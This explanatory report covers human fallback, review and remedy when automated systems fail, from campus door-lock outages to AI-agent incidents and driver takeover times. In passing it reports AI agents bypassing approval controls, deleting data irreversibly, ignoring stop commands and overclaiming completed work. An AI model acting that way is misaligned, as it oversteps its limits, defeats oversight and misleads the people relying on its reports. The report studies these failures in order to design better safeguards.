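# Human fallback and remedy when automated systems fail, and timely review where delay does harm

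## What human fallback is

Human fallback is an arrangement in which a person takes over when an automated system fails or when someone disputes its result. That person needs the means and authority to act. An automated system here is software or a machine that makes, or largely determines, a decision or action affecting people. It may use artificial intelligence, but door card readers and payroll programs also qualify.

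A failed door lock is a simple example of when people need human fallback. At about one in the morning on 10 January 2025, Joaquin Mestre, a first-year student at the University of North Carolina, could not open his residence hall with his key fob. He tried entrances on three levels. It was about 27°F (−3°C) and nobody else was outside, so after about five minutes he phoned his resident advisor. The advisor let him into the lobby but could not open the separately encrypted lock on his suite, and had to find a community director to help get a key. According to The Daily Tar Heel's *'No socks, just boxers:' Students stuck outside after key fob malfunctions* (2025), the cause was a programming error in the switch back from winter break, when the university had disabled most fobs for security. Reports reached the housing office at 12:07, and staff restored the system at 1:18.

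That hour illustrates most of the terms used in this subject. Mestre's phone call was the handover, which passes a case or control of a machine from the automated system to a person. The key was a manual override, a control that lets someone bypass the system directly. The lobby was a safe holding state, because he could wait there without further harm even though he still couldn't get to bed. If anyone had doubted that he lived in the building, he would have needed human review, in which a person takes a fresh look at the case. Remedy means putting the failure right for the person affected by changing the result, undoing its consequences and compensating for what can't be undone. For Mestre, opening the door was most of the remedy. A worker whose pay a computer has stopped needs more, possibly including interim relief, which is temporary protection such as continued payment until the review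 ends.

Whether help comes soon enough depends on the time to harm, the interval between the failure and the point at which serious or irreversible harm occurs. A system is time-critical if its failure does serious harm before an ordinary review could finish. A coat and a phone lengthen the time to harm, but another student that night had neither. The student had stepped out in boxer shorts and spent about ten minutes on an outdoor balcony banging on the door until a roommate woke up. The error also hit nearly every residence hall at once. This was a simultaneous failure, in which many cases go wrong from a shared cause and all need a person at the same moment. An advisor who has to look for a key can help only one student at a time.

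### Three kinds of failure

An automated system can stop, it can run and give a wrong result, or something it depends on can fail. These distinctions draw on standard engineering vocabulary. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. It is a halt failure when the service stops and a content failure when the information delivered is wrong. The paper treats power, communication links and outside data sources as part of the infrastructure around the system, so the third case describes a cause of failure, which may look like either of the other two to the user. This report treats it separately because the people who can repair it often work for another organisation, and because the fallback may rely on the same power, links or data.

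A stopped system is at least easy to notice. On 16 August 2026 the server behind the card readers at the University of Alaska Fairbanks needed recovery, and it was successfully restarted about three hours after the first public notice. Staff wrote in the University of Alaska's *Lenel Access Control (Card Swipe) Partial Outage* (2026) that building coordinators might know other ways into particular rooms, but that there was "no widespread workaround". Under Missouri S&T's *Card access outage and procedure update*, by contrast, department chairs and directors hold special outage keys for their own electronic doors, and the campus police and the access control office hold further sets.

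Wrong results are harder to catch. The readers in North Carolina were running, but they refused people who lived there. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish signalled failures, where a detecting mechanism raises a warning, from unsignalled ones. A wrong refusal that looks like any other refusal is unsignalled. The first person to detect it is usually the person it hurts, who may mistake the cause, as Mestre did in blaming a wet fob. Some systems estimate their own chance of error and send a case to a person when the estimate passes a set level, called the handover threshold. This helps only if the estimate tends to be higher when the system is wrong.

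The definition of fallback covers disputed results as well as obvious breakdowns because a system can do exactly what its specification requires and still fail, if the specification is incomplete or wrong. Avižienis and colleagues accept that such failures "may require judgment to identify". If a benefits program rejects a claimant under a rule that nobody meant to apply to her, the operator can truthfully report that the software is working, and only a person looking at her case can settle whether it has failed.

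When a system fails because something it depends on has failed, often nobody had listed that dependency in advance. Stanford UIT, the university's computing department, has published an unusually full account of what its doors depend on. They need power at the network switches, application servers, access panels and readers. If the network fails but the power stays on, the readers still admit people, but nobody can change their instructions. If the power fails, most wired readers run on batteries for roughly four hours, then lock against anyone without a key while still letting people out. About 650 readers have no battery and change state at once. In a building without a generator, the internet phones last up to 20 minutes. The desk phone inside, the obvious way to reach a building manager, might therefore have stopped working hours before someone is locked out.

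Facebook had a more serious version of this problem in October 2021, when a network outage took down both its services and its staff badges. Fox Business' *Facebook employees' badges not allowing them in buildings amid outage* reported that employees trying to help fix the outage could not get into buildings. Security engineers who arrived on site could not enter the secure areas that held the servers. The company had people with the skill and authority to fix the outage, but it had left them dependent on the network that had failed.

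### Approval and opting out

People often mistake two other arrangements for fallback. One is having a person approve every decision. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw the distinction by asking what happens if the human does nothing. The person is a gate if the process needs a human contribution before it can produce any output, and a switch if the process runs by default but a human can prevent, change or override the output. The difference can be subtle in practice. Levels five and six of a well-known scale of automation are adjacent, but at level five the computer acts only if the human approves, while at level six it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time.

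Fallback is mostly a switch, though it does not fit this scheme perfectly. When a system has stopped, there is no default output to correct, so the manager with the key simply makes the decision. Appeals are also awkward to place, because Baum and Laux reserve correction of an individual decision for someone who can step in before it takes effect, and treat later, periodic review as a way to shape the system's future behaviour. Fallback also has to include a clerk who reopens a claim that the computer refused last week, which corrects a single decision after it has already done some damage.

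A person who checks an automated system's decisions may not be able to take over when the system fails. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine kinds of role that lawmakers give to humans in automated decisions. It distinguishes error correction from resilience, in which the human acts as the backstop when a system malfunctions or breaks down. One person can fill several roles, but the work differs. Somebody hired to check a program's outputs has nothing to check when the program is down, and may never have learned to do the job without it.

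The other arrangement is opting out, which means choosing a human route before the automated system has done anything. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) reports that Colorado once required applicants for unemployment benefits to verify their identity with a smartphone, with no human alternative readily available, and that many people without smartphones could not get benefits at all. An opt-out would have helped them, but it doesn't help someone who willingly uses an automated system and then gets a wrong answer. The same clerk or telephone operator may serve both groups, which is probably why the two ideas are so easily confused. The *Blueprint* puts opting out and fallback under one heading, but it says people should be able to opt out "where appropriate" and does not qualify its promise of fallback in this way.

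### The White House principle

The *Blueprint* remains the fullest policy statement of the idea. The office published it in October 2022 as five principles for automated systems that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, whether or not they use AI. Its definition of automated systems excludes "passive computing infrastructure" such as networking and data storage, so it would cover the door that stops working when a campus network fails, but not the network itself. The fifth principle is titled "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback", where "human consideration" means roughly what this report calls human review.

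The office called the *Blueprint* a white paper, and the legal disclaimer stated that it was non-binding, did not constitute US government policy and created no right that a person could enforce in court. The web version is now in the archive of the Biden White House, under a banner describing it as "frozen in time". Binding duties have to come from statutes and regulations, but the *Blueprint* is useful because it describes so completely what a working fallback would involve.

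According to the White House text, "there will always be situations for which the system fails", however rigorously an automated system is tested, and the public deserves human review as protection against these outlying or unexpected cases. The text adds that people should not have to wait when the system is time-critical, and that many such systems already have an immediate remedy, such as a building manager who can open a door when the card system fails.

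The example illustrates what fallback means, but it is doubtful evidence that fallback exists, and the text offers no evidence for "many". The Hudson Valley Post's *Key Fob Failure Leaves Hudson Valley Tenants in Sub-Zero Cold* describes an apartment complex in New York State that had no physical keys, where staff had to reset dead fobs from office computers. Residents reported at least five lockouts in under a week. One resident, locked out at around 5 a.m. in about 5°F (−15°C), waited nearly an hour for someone to respond. The source is a local outlet relaying tenants' accounts, but one such building is enough to show that a manager may exist, and even have the authority to help, and still be no use at the hour when the door fails.

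The *Blueprint* names four kinds of time-critical system, and presents the list as open-ended:

- systems related to voting
- automated access systems, for buildings and otherwise
- systems that form a critical component of healthcare
- systems that can withhold wages or otherwise cause immediate financial penalties

For all of these, the White House text calls for help to be available immediately "or, where possible, available before the harm occurs". Help before the harm matters most for money and votes. An employer's software can flag a deduction before payday, and election officials can contact a voter whose signature a computer has rejected while there is still time to count the ballot, whereas nobody can know in advance which fob will fail. According to the White House text, at least 24 states have laws requiring that voters get such a chance to correct a ballot.

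It then sets seven tests for any fallback, time-critical or not.

| Test | What the White House text asks for |
|---|---|
| Proportionate | More staff, training and safeguards where the system has more power over people's rights, opportunities or access |
| Accessible | A route that is easy to find and use, tested with people who had trouble with the automated system and people with disabilities |
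| Convenient | No unreasonable burden compared with the automated route |
| Equitable | Outcomes that are fair beside those of the automated system, and equitable access for underserved communities |
| Timely | Review that starts and finishes in time, judged for the particular system, with enough staff and regular checks |
| Effective | A new decision that takes hold throughout the system, reversal of the old one's consequences, and safeguards against a repeat |
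| Maintained | Support for as long as the automated system remains in use |

The test of effectiveness is the most demanding because it covers everything that followed from the decision, as well as the decision itself. One of the White House's own cases shows how a fallback can fail much earlier, at the decision itself. A hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's, and staff refused her pain relief. She tracked down the explanation herself. Doctors had the training and, as far as she could tell, the facts they needed to help, but they were still afraid to override the system, and she went without.

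None of the seven tests sets a numerical threshold. What counts as "timely" depends on the system, and the office left later technical standards to define it in minutes or days. None of the tests requires the reviewer to be independent of whoever made or ran the first decision, either. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a shorter practical test that does cover this. The test is whether someone affected by a decision can find out how to contest it, whether an impartial reviewer will promptly review it, and whether the resulting reasons and remedy make sense by publicly declared standards. The *Blueprint* covers explanation under a separate principle.

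The White House asked for disclosure rather than fixed limits. Operators should regularly publish, in machine-readable form, the number and type of requests for human help, the fallback they used, any repeated requests, and how long people waited. They should give the mean wait for each type of request and also the maximum, because a mean can hide a long wait. If 99 locked-out residents get in after two minutes and one waits an hour, the mean is about two and a half minutes. Both figures would still miss people who never make a request, such as the student on the balcony with no phone, because waiting times are normally measured from the request.

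The office conceded that people make mistakes and that a human fallback "will not always have the right answer"; its value is as a check on the machine. The office also called for recurring training against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Michigan's experience gives some idea of how often machines and human reviewers can be wrong. The state's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud and seize wages and tax refunds with no human involved. A later audit, which Crootof and colleagues cite, found that 93 percent of those accusations were wrong, as were 44 percent of the accusations in which a human reviewer had taken part.

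## Why failures remain after testing, and how they reach a person

The White House's premise that some failures survive even rigorous testing follows from arithmetic. Suppose an automated system fails in a fraction p of cases, and that the outcome of one test doesn't affect the next. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n passes and no failures can work out the largest p for which that result is still plausible. The usual cut-off is a probability of 5 percent, which gives (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3. The highest failure rate compatible with the tests, at 95 percent confidence, is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

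The rule is common in medicine. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors and sees no cardiac arrests among the first 100. The true risk could still be as high as 3 percent.

Software handles far more cases than a hospital ward. After 10,000 clean tests, the ceiling on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, which allows up to 1,500 failures a year in a system that people use 5 million times a year. The actual number may be lower, or even zero, but the operator has no grounds to plan for zero. To bring the ceiling down to one failure a year, the tester would need 15 million clean tests, equal to three years of real use.

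Testing on roughly that scale is sometimes realistic. According to *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), 4.61 million clean tests would support a claim of one failure in a million at 99 percent confidence, and many programs embedded in devices are probably small enough that millions of tests would be easy to run. (The 3 becomes 4.61 because the cut-off is now 1 percent.) Some important systems have less demanding targets. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) cites a target of one failure in 10,000 demands for the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. By the same formula, about 46,000 clean tests would support that claim.

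Testing cannot verify the strictest reliability targets because it would take too long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Even these estimates are optimistic, because they assume a constant failure rate and stop at the first failure, which is too little data for a precise estimate.

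They also examined two ways around the problem. A developer can fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the share of inputs that failed fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the target would take about 340,000 years. Alternatively, separate teams can write versions of the same program and use the majority result. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would allow. An operator may be tempted to use a second program as the fallback instead of a person,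 but that program may make the same mistakes as the first.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to the same standard would take only about 1.3 years. Payroll, which runs once or twice a month, might qualify. But the tester also has to know whether each answer is right, which for payroll could mean working out by hand what every employee should get.

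### Why live systems do worse

The ceiling of 3/n holds only if testers draw each kind of case with the same probability as it will have in operation, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains. Testers also have to recognise failures when they happen. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a "no events" result to ask how thoroughly anyone looked and for how long. The same questions apply to software tests, because a test that gives a wrong answer counts as clean if nobody notices the error.

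Automated systems often face conditions that differ from those their designers had in mind. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the driver died. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, attributes the crash to lighting and obstacles that were too rare in the training data.

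People in rare circumstances raise a similar problem. Suppose one applicant in a thousand has an unusual circumstance. A random set of 10,000 tests will include about ten such applicants, and if the system handles all ten correctly, that is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent for this group. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so small a sample.) The system could therefore fail a quarter of the group without exceeding the overall ceiling of 3 in 10,000. Over 5 million uses, that would be 1,250 failures, all among this group's 5,000 cases.

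Failures can also arise when an automated system interacts with other systems. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in December 2025, Amazon assigned a bug to Kiro, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks in several steps on a user's behalf). Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to live systems, but Kiro had inherited an engineer's access rights and could bypass that requirement. It took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Testing the agent or the approval procedure alone would probably not have revealed this problem.

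### What a person can add

A person can find out facts that were never in the data. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system assessing a claimant whose income records conflict with what she declared, or whose hardship nobody has documented. A caseworker can phone her and ask. The caseworker may also have discretion to depart from a rule when it produces a result that nobody intended. Some errors take only common sense to spot, such as the hospital record that mixed up a woman's prescriptions with her dog's.

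A reviewer who sees the same file, applies the same rule and has no permission to depart from it will give the claimant the same decision, only later. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. People with the authority to intervene also need training and information. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could override the software that pushed the plane's nose down, but they had too little of either to do so reliably, and two planes crashed. Handing a case to a reviewer who has no extra information and makes more mistakes than the machine adds errors.

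### Three routes to a person

A case can reach a person because the system detects a fault or reports low confidence in its result, or because the person affected complains. The EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own capabilities, and it lists the belief that a system will pick out its own odd cases among the flawed assumptions about human oversight. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built a way to pass the case to a human.

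Faults are easiest to detect when something has plainly broken, such as a server that doesn't respond or a form with a missing field, but software can hide even a plain breakdown. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the logs of 58 failed runs by Magentic-One, a team of AI agents that work together. In 26 of them, a content filter at the model's provider had shut down the agent in charge. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced, so the user received a wrong answer instead of an error message.

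The same researchers had a language model read 95 failed runs by several such teams in full. In 72 percent of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those, no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31 percent of runs, but no response removed the underlying error. Because the sample included only failed runs, the study can't show how often agents catch their mistakes in time. But it suggests that an operator shouldn't count a warning in a log as a handover to a person.

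Low confidence is a subtler signal than a breakdown because it has to come from a system that otherwise seems to be working. When a system gives a confident wrong answer, nothing has broken and the estimated chance of error stays below the threshold for handing the case to a person, so the system issues the result like any other.

The remaining check is the person affected, who has to notice the error and have a reason to report it. Wang, Xiao and colleagues describe a flaw in login code written by the agent of Lovable, a service that builds applications. The logic was backwards, so the code shut out legitimate users and let in everyone else. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. A customer who can't log in will probably complain, but an intruder won't. People are just as unlikely to complain when the wrong answer is good news. The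 UK's healthcare regulator found in 2018 that Babylon Health's symptom checker had missed serious conditions such as heart attacks, and a patient who is falsely reassured has no reason to ask for a second opinion.

The Kiro and Lovable cases come from a collection of 695 documented incidents, which Wang, Xiao and colleagues sorted into 12 overlapping types of failure. Four of these types concern what happens after something goes wrong.

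| Type of failure | Incidents | User involved at each step | Agent mostly on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| The failure was visible, but nobody had a real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| The people affected could not undo the damage or get a proper remedy | 42 | 22 | 20 |

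The 60 incidents with no timely chance to intervene include a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, too little time for a reviewer to read the first warning. In one of the failed attempts to stop an agent, a director at Meta used her phone to tell it repeatedly to stop deleting her email. The agent kept going and had irreversibly deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer and killed the program.

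These counts are incomplete because of how the researchers gathered the cases. They searched two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, by product name, by the tag "agentic" and by the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates they had 950 candidates, and they rejected 255 after checking the original reports. They then screened a random 280 of the 2,775 records the search had not returned, and found 23 that qualified. At that rate, the search would have missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of all the qualifying incidents in the two collections.

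Both collections also depend on what the public hears about, which may over-represent severe outcomes and consumer products, so the researchers do not treat their counts as estimates of how common each failure is. The count of 152 unnoticed errors is the most likely to be too low, because someone has to discover an error before anyone can document it. The concentration of 54 out of 60 in the last column is more persuasive, because a person has fewer chances to step in when an agent works alone. But the incidents with more independent agents are mostly recent, so changes in products and press coverage may explain part of the difference.

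### How well AI models predict their own errors

Low-confidence handover relies on the system's estimate of its own error, which can be good in two ways. A model is well calibrated, in the sense used in *When Confidence Fails* (2026), if about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. A badly calibrated model can still rank its answers correctly, with higher confidence on the ones that are more often right. Ranking is enough to decide which cases a person should see first, but choosing a percentage threshold also requires calibration.

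Models have become much better at declining factual questions they would get wrong. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark whose score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. In 2025 only 4 of 40 models scored above zero, and the best reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. On the late 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67, even though Artificial Analysis has removed the questions that had become too easy.

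Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 percent of the questions correctly, and its score implies that it got about 12 percent wrong. It declined or only partly answered the remaining 9 percent. If an operator handed cases to a person only when the model declined or gave a partial answer, the person would see 9 cases in every 100, and about 12 wrong answers would pass without review. When they lacked a right answer, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 gave a wrong one only 4 percent of the time, compared with more than half for Claude Fable 5.2. A model can achieve a low rate without knowing much, however, as the next lowest, 8 percent, came from the very small LFM3-1.7B.

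Stating an accurate probability is harder for a model than simply choosing whether to decline. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25 percent each time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the only human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with a minute per question. Five models did worse than the guesser would. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, nearly always stated either about 25 percent or more than 80, so any threshold between those values would separate its answers in nearly the same way.

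Calibration can also fail badly on difficult work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of solving. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average stated chance was 62 percent. It solved 9 of them, or 10 percent, which is impressive mathematically but far below its forecast. Its estimates were still useful for ranking the problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75 percent chance, and only 5 of the other 70.

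Even ranking answers by a model's stated confidence sometimes fails. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the narrow task in its title. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. The paper cites the possible explanation that training a model to imitate examples tends to keep its confidence calibrated, while training it to earn rewards tends to make it overconfident.

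An agent's final report on a long task serves as an informal statement of confidence. If operators hand over to a person only when the agent reports trouble, they can miss failures that the report leaves out. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 12 models by asking them to review sets of files. In 68 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single line was enough for a file to count as read. In 80 percent of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The record of which files each agent had opened always showed whether the review was complete, so an operator would do better to trigger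 handover from that record than from the report.

Two methods partly reduce models' overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models are more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user, and that separating the step that produces an answer from the step that judges it reduces overconfidence. Training can also help. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), Hathidara rewarded a small agent for predicting whether its current attempt would succeed, and the average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent worked in a simulated household, so the result may not apply to a benefits office.

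Good results from a failure predictor can also mislead. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that a predictor can score well just by recognising hard tasks, without being able to tell a failed attempt from a successful one at the same task. Such a predictor would help an operator decide which kinds of case to give to people from the start, but it would not help find an ordinary-looking case that went wrong. Buyers often can't check any of this in advance because developers tend not to publish the figures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) found no calibration results in any of the model evaluations it reviewed.

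### The handover rule

Even with a perfect estimate of error, an operator has to decide how much risk justifies a person's time. The classic answer is the reject option, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970. It lets a program decline to answer for a penalty of c, where a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out Chow's rule for a yes-or-no question. The program answers yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answers no if it is below c, and declines in between. If c is 0.2, the program declines when the probability of yes is between 20 and 80 percent, because either answer would have at least a 20 percent chance of being wrong.

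Chow's rule applies to the special situation in which whoever receives a declined case is always right, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains. Researchers dropped that assumption in later work on "learning to defer". For example, *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) presents a method that adapts the program to the particular expert who receives its declined cases. If only accuracy matters, the best policy is to follow either the program or the expert, whichever is more likely to be right. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extends this result to several experts.

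Fallback also costs money and time. Let p be the chance that the machine is wrong, L the loss if a wrong decision stands, h the cost of a review, q the chance that the reviewer is wrong, and D the cost of waiting for the review. Letting the machine decide costs pL on average, and handing over costs h + qL + D. The system should therefore hand over when

**pL > h + qL + D**

or, dividing by L, when p is greater than q + (h + D)/L. With a perfect reviewer and no waiting this reduces to Chow's rule, with c equal to h/L. If reviews are free and immediate, it reduces to comparing p with q.

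Suppose a wrong decision costs $1,000, a review costs $10, reviewers are wrong 5 percent of the time, and waiting costs $2 a minute. With a 15-minute wait, handing a case to a reviewer costs $10 + $50 + $30 = $90, so the handover threshold is a 9 percent chance that the system is wrong. With an hour's wait, it costs $10 + $50 + $120 = $180, and the threshold is 18 percent.

A case with a 12 percent chance of error, and so an expected loss of $120, should go to a person if one is free in 15 minutes but stay with the machine if the wait is an hour. The wait, which depends largely on staffing, therefore affects how many wrong decisions people are left with. A manager who watches only the queue could miss this, because the queue no longer includes the cases the system has stopped handing over.

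The rule works only if L and p are accurate. L has to include the loss to the person affected. An operator that counts only the $50 a mistake costs it, and ignores the claimant's waiting time, would set the threshold at 25 percent and send too few cases to a person. An overconfident system has the same effect because it understates p. If it puts the chance of error at 5 percent when the true figure is 15, it will keep a case that a person should have seen within the quarter-hour. The operator can correct for this by having people check a random sample of confident decisions and using the measured error rate in place of the system's estimate. The sample would also reveal some of the errors that nobody complains about.

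The flat rate of $2 a minute is probably the least realistic part of the example. Delay may do almost no harm for hours and then a great deal at once, when the polls close or the rent falls due. If the review would finish after that moment, D includes most of the harm that the review was meant to prevent, and the rule leaves the case with the machine no matter how likely the machine is to be wrong. If the system has a safe holding state, D stays close to zero and the threshold in the example falls to 6 percent.

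## How much time there is, and what to do when a person would come too late

Help has to arrive before the harm does. Someone has to notice the failure and reach a person who can help, and that person has to understand the case and act on it. These steps usually follow one another, so their times add up, and the fallback works only if

**time to notice + time to reach a person + time to understand + time to act < time to harm**

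This is the fallback's time budget. One slow step can break it even if the others are quick. The North Carolina student on the balcony noticed the problem immediately, and a roommate could open the door in seconds, but waking a roommate without a phone took about ten minutes.

The time a person needs to understand the situation is easy to overlook, because someone who has arrived seems to be helping already. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) count advice that an operator can't understand in time as a failure in its own right, since the delay cancels the benefit of the advice. Their example is an imaginary scheduling tool for air traffic controllers, inspired by a real incident from December 2023. A controller with a complex, heavy workload missed an earlier chance to land an aircraft that had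 declared a fuel emergency.

The table below applies the budget to three failures. The times for the pump and the wage are rough because they vary with the person and the employer.

| | Car signals its driver to take over | Insulin pump fails | Employer's software wrongly stops a wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | Often 10 seconds or less | Hours if insulin stops, perhaps under an hour if the pump delivers too much | Days, until rent is due |
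| Notice | About a second, or never if the driver sleeps through the alarm | Seconds with an alarm, hours if a tube leaks silently | On payday, unless someone checks earlier |
| Reach a person | No time, as the driver is in the seat | No time if the wearer can cope alone, otherwise minutes to hours | Minutes to days, depending on office hours |
| Understand | A few seconds | Minutes, to test blood sugar and find the fault | Hours or days, to check contracts and timesheets |
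| Act | A few seconds | Minutes, to inject insulin or eat sugar | Hours or days, to send the money |

Suppose a worker finds on Friday evening that her wage hasn't arrived, and her rent is due on Tuesday. The payroll office opens on Monday morning, takes a day to check her case and sends a payment that arrives on Wednesday. If the office cut its checking time from a day to an hour, the money would arrive on Tuesday, in time for the rent. A weekend phone line would also get it there by Tuesday, without faster checking. If she had found out a week before payday, the money would have arrived before the rent was due without either change.

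### How long drivers need

The car's budget is the one that researchers have measured most thoroughly, because they can stage the same failure again and again in a simulator. They study conditional automation, in which the car drives itself and the driver may read or watch a film, but has to take over when the car reaches its limits. In a typical experiment, the participant is busy with some other task when a warning sounds and an obstacle lies ahead. The takeover time runs from the warning to the driver's first braking, steering or press of a button. (These researchers use "time budget" more narrowly, for the time between the warning and the obstacle or other limit.)

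*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the warning counted down from 60 seconds, so it is probably a poor measure of how fast those drivers could have reacted.

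Drivers are slower to take over from an automated car when they have more time. In experiments that compared short and long time budgets, the average takeover took 1.35 seconds longer with the long budget. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat before they take the wheel. A quick takeover can therefore be a sign of danger, and Zhang and colleagues argue that designers shouldn't necessarily aim for one.

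Using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds to the time drivers took to take back control. In a separate study by some of the same researchers, drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the warning. Drivers with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer to take back control than alert drivers with nothing else to do. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or a vibration than to a visual warning alone, although these last comparisons rest on five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect.

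The 2.72-second average is probably too optimistic for a rare failure on a real road. Drivers responded a second faster the second time they had to take over, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people in several conditions. Participants who never reacted had no takeover time, so the average left out the worst cases. Only five of the studies used a real car. Crashes depend more on the slowest drivers than on the average one, so Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe time budget from their data.

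Reports from the road show faster responses, but they may not represent ordinary drivers either. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles. One covered 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, and from its data they calculated an average response time of 1.14 seconds. The people at the wheel were probably test drivers, whose job was to watch the road.

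Takeover time also doesn't measure what the driver does next. In a 2013 experiment that the review covers, drivers given five seconds to take over did so after 2.10 seconds on average, and those given seven seconds did so after 2.89. Several studies, including this one, found that quick responses under time pressure often came with severe braking or steering. In another experiment that allowed five seconds, tired drivers braked harder than alert ones, chose worse paths and had a higher risk of crashing.

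In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) studied the quality of takeovers directly. They gave 57 people a memory task in a simulated car driving itself at 100 km/h. Seven seconds, or about 194 metres, before the car would reach a crash ahead, three beeps and a written message told them to take over. They then had to change lanes, pass the crash and return. Each person did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three of mental effort.

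Nobody crashed, but in heavier traffic drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. They did best when they had five or six seconds left after taking control. But the total budget was always seven seconds, so the drivers with the most time left were the ones who had reacted fastest. The experiment can't separate the benefit of extra time from whatever made those drivers quick.

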